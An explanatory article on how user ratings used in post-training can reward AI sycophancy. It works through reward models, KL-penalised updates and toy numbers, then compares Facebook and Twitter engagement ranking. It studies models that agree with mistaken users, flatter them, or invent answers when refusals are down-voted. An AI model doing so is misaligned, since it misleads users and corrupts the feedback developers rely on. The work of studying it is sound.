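# Telling corrective user feedback from pressure to please in updates to deployed AI models

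## How user feedback changes a model, and what a rating can mean

Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and recommender systems keep changing their models after release, partly in response to how users behave. User feedback includes pressing a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers, typing "that's wrong", keeping or deleting code an assistant wrote, and coming back the next day or staying away. Developers train the next version on this feedback and also use it to decide whether to release that version.

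Some user feedback exposes errors that no test had caught, while some rewards a model for flattering people, giving in to them or keeping them on the product for longer. In chatbots, the resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user even when this makes the chatbot's answers less accurate or its advice less sound. Both kinds of feedback often come through the same button, so a developer who wants only the error reports needs a way to separate them.

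### From a rating to a new version

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then teaches it to behave like an assistant. Companies differ in the details, but the sequence in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a reasonable guide.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It trains the model to imitate good answers to prompts, written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually weights and combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. If the developer raises the weight on "users like it", a pleasing answer can overtake a correct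 one in the combined score even though neither answer's individual scores have changed.

A program can compute some of these numbers, for instance by running code to see whether it passes its tests. No program can directly compute whether a person would like an answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate it. They usually train it on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label saying which one a person or a model preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the standard method. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In the common version, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point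 higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded preferences. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no person reads, so a small bias in the recorded preferences affects the scores of all of them.

Before release, the developer tests the model on fixed sets of questions (offline evaluations), and staff try it by hand. A small share of users then get it in an A/B test, in which the developer randomly gives users different versions and compares their behaviour. If the results look good, everyone gets the new version, and the developer uses their reactions to develop the next one.

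User feedback is therefore used twice, as a reward signal during training and as a measure of quality in the A/B test. A model that has learned to please its users will also do well on a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B test is poorly suited to detecting faults caused by training on user approval.

### What users leave behind

Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, while developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour, such as keeping an edit or returning to the product. Much implicit feedback measures engagement, meaning how much people use a product.

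| Feedback | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One user's approval or disapproval at that moment | The reason, and often which part of the answer it concerns |
| Reaction, such as a heart | A feeling about a message | Whether the message was true or useful |
| Side-by-side vote | Which of two answers the user liked better | Which difference decided it, and whether either answer was good |
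| Typed follow-up | Often the exact complaint, sometimes a correction | Whether the user is right |
| Edit kept, changed or deleted | Whether the work was good enough to keep | Whether the user checked it |
| Another message or a return visit | Continued use | Whether satisfaction, habit or an unsolved problem lay behind it |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are the most common form of user feedback and perhaps the least clear. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, usually through a two-way vote, often followed by a list of reasons or a text box. They also tested designs with 13 eBay users. Even on a simple screen with one generated item, some thought they were rating that item and others thought they were rating the whole feature. Some of those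 asked to imagine a harmful answer first looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs. The sample is too small to show how common such confusion is, but it shows that a thumbs-down may not be about the answer above it.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can also be very scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found votes on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations with Cider Chat, a coding assistant. By contrast, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users voted at least once on a chatbot open to the public in 2022. In both cases users chose whether to vote, so a developer who trains on the votes is training on the habits of people who like to vote.

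A side-by-side vote has the advantage that harsh and generous judges alike must pick a winner, but it doesn't record why they picked it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, point out that such preferences mix agreement with an answer's values with its factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Some qualities can affect ratings much more than others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters' overall scores with their separate marks for ten kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

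Typed follow-ups give more information than ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a scheme with four forms of complaint: users rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, say so and supply a correction, or ask for something that was missing. But the wording doesn't show whether the user is right. Among the ChatGPT messages in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), one user insists that the answer is A, and another thinks the model must be wrong because a friend got 84 out of 100.

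Users give implicit feedback without pressing a rating button, but the same behavior can mean opposite things. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. Because a model's output is partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the logs contain a rough natural experiment. Of 13 combinations of model and conversation log with enough data for a precise estimate, seven showed a drop of between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though one had an apparent rise of 8 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include a fall. Kireyev traces that rise to persistent users who were retrying the request. Their extra messages meant that the conversation had failed, but a dashboard of message counts would have recorded them as engagement.

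### Corrective feedback, preference pressure and personal preference

Corrective feedback points to something that would be a defect for anyone making the same request. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) applied nearly the same test by asking a model whether complaints from real conversations contained something that should apply to all future users who ask the same thing. In their example of a complaint that fails, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The recipe had nothing wrong with it, and the next person may not want a vegan one. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts, so the proportion is approximate, but about half of the apparent negative feedback in those conversations did not apply to users in general.

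The vegan request is a legitimate personal preference, neither an error report nor a push towards flattery. A model should honour it in that conversation, and perhaps remember it for that user. It becomes a problem only if training makes the model apply it to everyone.

Preference pressure is feedback that rewards flattery, compliance or engagement whether or not the answer is right or good for the user. A thumbs-up on a warm, accurate answer does no harm by itself, but it is preference pressure if the same user would also have given a thumbs-up to a warm, false answer. Nobody can tell this from a single vote, because the user saw only one of the two answers.

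Consider four invented users who each press thumbs-down:

- A user asks how many days February 2024 had. The model says 28, and the right answer is 29. The vote is corrective feedback on a false answer.
- A user shares a business plan that counts the same income twice. The model points this out, and the user, who had hoped for praise, votes it down. That is preference pressure against an unwelcome truth.
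- A user asks for help reading a partner's private messages in secret. The model declines. The vote is preference pressure against a proper refusal.
- A user gets a sound explanation in five paragraphs and wanted two sentences. The vote expresses a personal preference.

The developer's log contains four identical entries.

In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, Pasch (2025) found that refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. Kireyev gives the figures as 8% and 36%. The user's purpose, good or bad, seems to matter little to how people judge a model's response. In an experiment reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

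Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A refusal without an explanation scored about 1.2 on a five-point scale. The low score is partly fair, since every question had a known answer that a better assistant would have given. But a reward signal built from these satisfaction ratings would teach a model to make up an answer when it doesn't know one.

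The share of feedback that is corrective probably changes as models improve. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of the 2022 chatbot's messages, and the reasons they ticked were mostly defects almost anyone would recognize, such as a reply that made no sense or was off topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, suggest that as basic failures become rarer, other kinds of conversation take up a larger share of the votes. They classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when a conversation showed signs that the user had acted on the model's script and regretted it, but above average when it showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. This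 is what one would expect if people vote down the harm they notice, since someone who has just come to believe something false sees no reason to complain.

A rating may also express no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often rate without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever is in view. Two people may also interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as supportive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority judgment on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters were recruited to give judgments, and it is unclear whether users who rate a response in passing are any more consistent.

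### How a small tilt in the votes becomes a large change in the model

In this invented example, a small preference for agreement is enough to reward a model for agreeing with users who are wrong. Suppose users state an opinion in every prompt and are right 80% of the time. When they are right, the correct answer agrees with them, and they approve of it 80% of the time. When they are wrong, they approve of a correct answer 50% of the time and of an answer that agrees with them 65% of the time.

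In this example, users are right 80% of the time, and when they are right they approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them. When they are wrong, they approve of 50% of the answers that correct them and 65% of the answers that agree with them. A model that always answers correctly earns an approval rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, which is 74%. A model that always agrees earns 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 65%, which is 77%, but its accuracy is 80% instead of 100%. Approval rises by three points even though these users are not especially vain and approve of half the corrections they receive.

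Training does not chase reward without limit. The standard objective, in the form that Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write it, subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average reward − beta × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, and averages this over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. Beta sets the price of drift, so a small beta lets the model move a long way for a little extra reward. The best possible solution has a simple form:

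new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / beta), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

The case of two possible answers, agreeing or correcting, shows where this comes from. Let *p* be the chance of agreeing, so the odds of agreeing are *p* / (1 − *p*). As *p* rises, expected reward grows at a rate equal to the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting (the reward gap). The penalty for moving away from the starting model grows at a rate of beta times the change in the log-odds of agreeing since training began. These rates are equal at the best value of *p*, so training multiplies the starting odds of agreeing by exp(reward gap / beta).

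With the approval rate as the reward, the invented numbers give a reward gap of 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 on prompts where the user is wrong. If beta is 0.05 and the starting model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time (odds of about 0.43), the multiplier is exp(3), or about 20. The new odds are about 8.6, so the model now agrees with mistaken users about 90% of the time. Across all prompts, its accuracy drops from 94% to 82%, but approval rises by just under two points, so an A/B test based on thumbs ratings would show a modest improvement.

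The result depends heavily on the starting point and on beta. With beta at 0.5, the same gap would move agreement only from 30% to about 37%. A model that began by agreeing with mistaken users 1% of the time would end near 17% even at the low beta, because there was so little agreement to multiply. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that when the pressure is weak, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. (Their beta is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means stronger pressure.) They then used publicly available reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers to prompts in which a user pushed a wrong answer. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The invented example is thus a bad case rather than a typical one, though a third of the cases in which users are wrong is a lot for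 a product with millions of users.

A second reward signal can cancel the tilt toward agreement. Adding 0.15 to the reward for a correct answer removes the gap and keeps agreement at 30%, while adding 0.20 lowers agreement to about 14%. Bhalla and colleagues use the exponential formula similarly, to subtract unwanted traits from what a model learns. But someone has to know which answers are correct before they can add this reward, and the votes don't include that information.

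### The identification problem

A hypothetical log covers only prompts in which the user stated an opinion. Users approved of 65% of the answers that agreed with their opinion and 50% of the answers that contradicted it. The model agreed 30% of the time.

If the users were wrong on all these prompts, the extra approval for agreement is preference pressure, and training with a beta of 0.05 cuts the share of correct answers from 70% to 10%. Now suppose the users were right, and approved half of the model's mistaken contradictions only because they deferred to its confidence. The extra approval for agreement is then corrective feedback, and the same training raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 90%. The votes, the reward model and the update are the same in both cases.

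Statisticians call this an identification problem. The two explanations predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can show which is correct. A million more votes would only make the 65% and 50% estimates more precise. Choosing the simpler explanation may not help either, as a theoretical paper on a related question suggests in its title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

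To separate the causes of a rating, a developer needs information from outside it, such as a test that the code must pass or the judgment of an expert who knows the answer. A second rater who did not write the prompt might also help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training is more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also judges the reply, partly because that person tends to reward their own misconceptions. In a deployed product, the person who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is nearly always the person who asked. Asking users for their reasons helps with matters of taste, since someone who ticks "too long" has said what they wanted. It helps much less with truth, because a user who is mistaken about the answer will tick "inaccurate" in good faith. Many questions people now ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job or how to answer an angry brother,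 can't be settled by a test, and experts would disagree about them.

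## What Facebook and Twitter showed about ranking by engagement

Social media companies faced this problem years before anyone trained a chatbot on thumbs-up votes. A feed has far more posts than a user will read, so a recommender system decides which come first. Drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The system predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with a post, then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Somebody has to choose these weights, which do the same job as the weights on a chatbot's reward signals.

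### The price of a comment

In 2017 people were liking, commenting and resharing less on Facebook than before. That December the company chose a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", and in January 2018 it began ranking its News Feed to produce more of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users, though he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research suggesting that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos, which showed that staff feared users might eventually leave if engagement kept falling. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

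In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz lists the points that Facebook assigned to interactions at launch. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five different words to qualify. Facebook then reduced the total if the two people interacting were not close, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

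Facebook had a little over a month to choose these numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how much more the people who wrote them would post. So a comment was worth 30 points partly because comments encourage people to write more posts. Neither method measured whether a reader was better off for seeing the post. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made much the same criticism to Metz. Facebook replied that the measure was based on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that the company had tested three versions on some users before launch.

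In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of clicking "love" and a 1% chance of writing a long comment. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30, or 0.60. For a post attacking a politician, the same user has a 3% chance of clicking "like", an 8% chance of clicking "angry" and a 1% chance of writing a long comment. That post scores 0.03 + 0.40 + 0.30, or 0.73, and appears above the photo. If "angry" clicks earned no points, the political post would score 0.33 and the photo would come first. These scores leave out the discount for distant relationships, which would help the photo.

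The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. It is harder to say whether users were happier. Surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many thought their feeds had got worse, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal experiment from that year in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Zuckerberg had given improving well-being as the reason for the change, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that Facebook had kept off it for six months.

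Publishers and political parties quickly noticed the effects of the new ranking. Jonah Peretti, then head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones spreading. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. An internal memo that November reported that, across BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and domains, posts with more negative comments got more clicks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. These complaints came from organizations that wanted more reach, so the exact figures deserve some suspicion, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

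An ordinary A/B test would miss most of this because both groups of users see posts by the same publishers. If publishers respond to the new ranking by writing angrier posts, both groups' feeds get angrier and the difference between them barely changes.

### Counting anger as approval

The "angry" reaction is the clearest case of feedback that Facebook misread. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report the reasoning behind the extra weight on emoji: choosing one takes slightly more effort than a like, so the post must have made a stronger impression. But a strong impression can be a bad one. Zuckerberg himself once suggested in a public reply that users click "angry" to signal that they disliked something. Anyone who followed his advice was making a complaint, and the formula counted it as several likes and showed them more of the same. (Meta, as Facebook's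 parent company is now called, later trained a chatbot on another of these reactions, the heart.)

Facebook changed the weights several times:

| Period | Like | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The evidence came well before the last two cuts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. That year staff proposed lowering the weight of the riskier reactions, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute, preferring not to distinguish between emotions. Later research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. The choice of the final weight also involved public relations. Metz quotes a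 July 2020 document in which staff consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

Merrill and Oremus report that after Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. They do not say how large the declines were. Facebook also raised the weights of the "love" and "sad" reactions and stopped counting one-character comments at around the same time, so the change to the "angry" weight may not explain all of the declines.

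Reason (2021) pointed out that "love" had the same extra weight as "angry" and that users clicked it far more often, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. At five points each, and with 63 billion weekly likes, angry clicks would supply less than 2% of the points from these three buttons, so the News Feed did not run mainly on anger. But ranking compares individual posts, and angry clicks were concentrated on particular kinds of post, so they could still determine which of two political posts a user saw first.

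Facebook's public replies were general. Dani Lever, a spokesperson, said the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so it could reduce their distribution. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the company had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, another spokesperson, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

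Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero was easy to accept because it did not reduce activity. Another proposed fix lacked that advantage. The ranking also boosted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, and early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test, according to her notes, but would not launch the change if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the same measure the change was meant to correct.

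Facebook's penalties for harmful posts were a weaker safeguard than they looked. Facebook could halve a post's score if its classifiers judged the post harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so high that even half the score would keep a post at the top of the feed.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

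Journalists selected and partly summarized the Facebook documents. Outside researchers studied Twitter in an experiment with a published plan. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. At the time, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for two minutes.

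A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that the participant could not read them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing each person's engagement timeline with their own chronological one controls for whom they choose to follow.

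The tweets that Twitter's ranking picked were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side (0.17). Participants reported more anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the ranked tweets, but also more happiness. As a check, the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets, and its labels broadly agreed with the ratings of their content.

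For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they wanted the tweets picked by the engagement ranking slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets it picked less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking that went with more use also picked political tweets that participants said they wanted less.

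Milli and colleagues then built a simulated timeline for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted out of roughly twenty. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

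A participant who says "no" to a tweet from a political opponent may be tired of abuse, which nearly anyone would count as a defect, or may simply dislike being contradicted. Asking people what they want reduces the influence of impulsive clicks, but it doesn't separate these two reasons. The researchers had some success with a criterion from outside the ratings. When a participant rated several tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile ones first, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

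The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the pool of only about twenty tweets may have contained few civil posts from opponents to keep. The study also didn't measure lasting changes in belief. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, running for up to three months, found no significant effect of ranking on how much people disliked the other party.

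More recent data from X show a similar pattern. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in posts with the users' professed values. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted from among these tended not to (−0.15). In a replication, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, and replies much less so, yet published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A plausible explanation is that people reply to argue, and the ranking counts those replies as signs of interest. The study did not test this directly,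 and it recorded fewer than a thousand likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

### Why people can use a product more and get less from it

Companies usually defend engagement as a measure by saying that people wouldn't keep scrolling if they didn't like it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this reasoning to that of a host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host could more safely infer that the guest liked the food if it were salad.

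Their model gives each user two decision-makers, one impulsive and one considered. The impulsive one reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the considered one decides whether to stay. The considered one also decides whether to visit at all, knowing that the impulsive one may keep the session going too long. In the model, the user's real preferences are those of the considered one.

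The quantities are:

- *v*, the average value of an item while the user still wants to be there
- *W*, the value of spending that time on something else
- *q*, the chance after each item that the considered self would still benefit from another
- *p*, the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue

A session has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1 / (1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. Then the considered self has had enough, but the impulse carries the user on for another *p* / (1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives:

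items seen = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

If the second figure is negative, the user stays away. With *W* set at 1 and *v* at 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| Version of the feed | *q* | *p* | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content that holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
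| Content that is harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test comparing either of the middle two versions with the starting point would show a 40% rise in engagement, but the user's benefit rises by 40% in one version and falls by 80% in the other. Session length doesn't distinguish the two. In this model return visits don't either, because the user keeps coming back as long as the benefit is above zero. That is a reason for caution about return visits, which OpenAI has also used as a measure for ChatGPT. A company that kept making its content harder to put down would see engagement climb steadily until the user quit.

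In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, compelling content isn't necessarily bad for users. If posts become more valuable as they become harder to put down, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while, until benefit stops rising with engagement. The platform in the model is well-intentioned, and no profit motive conflicts with its users' interests. It serves them badly because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences.

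The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much real scrolling belongs to the third row of the table. It probably overestimates users a little by assuming that they know what a visit is worth to them and leave when it is worth nothing. Its main idea has some informal support from Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later say they don't like it. But the model leaves out a problem that matters more for chatbots. Someone may, after careful thought, sincerely value being told that they are right, and in this model such flattery would count as a benefit.

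### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

The most direct remedy is to ask users what they think of the content they see. Few people answer surveys, so platforms train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict what everyone else would have said. YouTube has for years surveyed some viewers about videos and used the predicted answers in its ranking. One version of its survey had options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". The options were skewed toward praise because, as several participants in the workshop reported, it is hard to get people to answer anything but 4 or 5 on ordinary five-point scales.

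Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for recommending short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs. The system then gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and moves those with a low one down.

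When Meta's earlier rules for guessing users' interests identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, and it found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Asking users what they thought did not reduce engagement in these tests, which helps explain why Meta adopted the approach.

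Survey non-response is hard to correct when it depends on the opinion being measured. Suppose 1,000 viewers liked a video and 1,000 regretted watching it, and 6% of the first group answer the survey but only 2% of the second. The company gets 60 good ratings and 20 bad ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers were satisfied when only 50% were. Meta weights its survey answers to correct for sampling and non-response. Weighting can correct for young people answering less often, if the company knows who is young, but not for regretful people of every age and country answering less often, because the company doesn't know which of the people who skipped the question regretted watching. Meta still lists bias in survey sampling and delivery among the things it wants to reduce.

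Even if every user answered a survey, the results would still depend on the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as the goal itself and assumes that they directly reflect a user's true satisfaction. But someone who believes in a fake cancer cure can truthfully report that a video promoting it matches their interests perfectly. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Workshop participants found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often draw significantly different answers.

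Platforms now commonly use surveys, but mostly to supplement engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them for ranking. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Outsiders can't easily check how much weight platforms give the answers today. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes a set of models whose inputs change frequently.

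### "Show less" buttons

A control that lets users ask for less of something should give better evidence of a complaint than an angry emoji, because the user clearly wants less. Social Media Today reported that choosing "Show Less" on a Facebook Reel temporarily lowers the video's ranking score. When Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%.

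But most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users use these controls, not counting the choice of whom to follow. Defaults matter far more. When Instagram users had to turn on a setting that hides like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. The few who do use controls may also have their own purposes. Some Twitter users reported posts or accounts to help their own side, and platforms have responded by limiting how much such signals can count.

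A click on "show less" also doesn't show whether a video is false or just about a sport the user finds dull. Looking at who complains can help. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of users were good at identifying accounts that post low-quality content. If people who usually disagree with each other all object to the same post, a defect in the post is a more likely explanation than personal taste. This isn't proof, though, because a true but unwelcome statement can annoy nearly everyone.

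### Waiting longer for the result

Some harms of a change appear only after users have had time to learn from it. Companies can look for these with a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get the change for months or years. In the best-known example, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness" on Google, in which people who have seen many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). A short test favors showing more ads, because revenue rises at once while users have barely begun to ignore them.

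To isolate the learning, an experimenter can show one group more ads than another for several weeks and then show both groups the same ads. If the first group now clicks less, the difference comes from what its members learned earlier. According to the abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper that describes this method, the main cause of ad blindness was the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked. The paper also builds a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures, so that Google need not wait for long-term results before every decision. In a blog post about the paper, also titled *Focus on the Long-term*, glinden (2022) says that Google later halved its advertising on mobile devices.

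Facebook and YouTube found similar reversals in experiments with holdout groups, and would have drawn the wrong conclusions if they had stopped after a few weeks. Facebook removed several quality controls, including penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken the holdout group's.

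But a holdout can reveal a harm only if the harm affects what the experiment measures. Most of these experiments measure activity, and people who are hooked, or misinformed but content, stay active. Broader measures such as well-being rarely move by more than 0.05 standard deviations in experiments lasting up to six months, so only the largest platforms have enough users to detect a change. Like shorter tests, holdouts also miss effects on publishers, who adapt to the ranking that most people get and so change what the holdout group sees too. Holdouts are also slow. A chatbot developer that replaces its model every few months would have to keep some users on an outdated one to learn how the update affected everyone else, and by then it would have trained the next version on feedback from the users who got the update.

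## Experiments on whether people rate flattering answers higher

A log of votes only shows how each user rated the answer they happened to get. Researchers running an experiment can instead prepare a flattering and a critical answer to the same question, show each to a random half of the participants, and compare the ratings. Several groups have now done this with thousands of people.

### Advice about personal conflicts

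In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots side with the people who consult them. They gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then calculated the share of answers that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that took a side.

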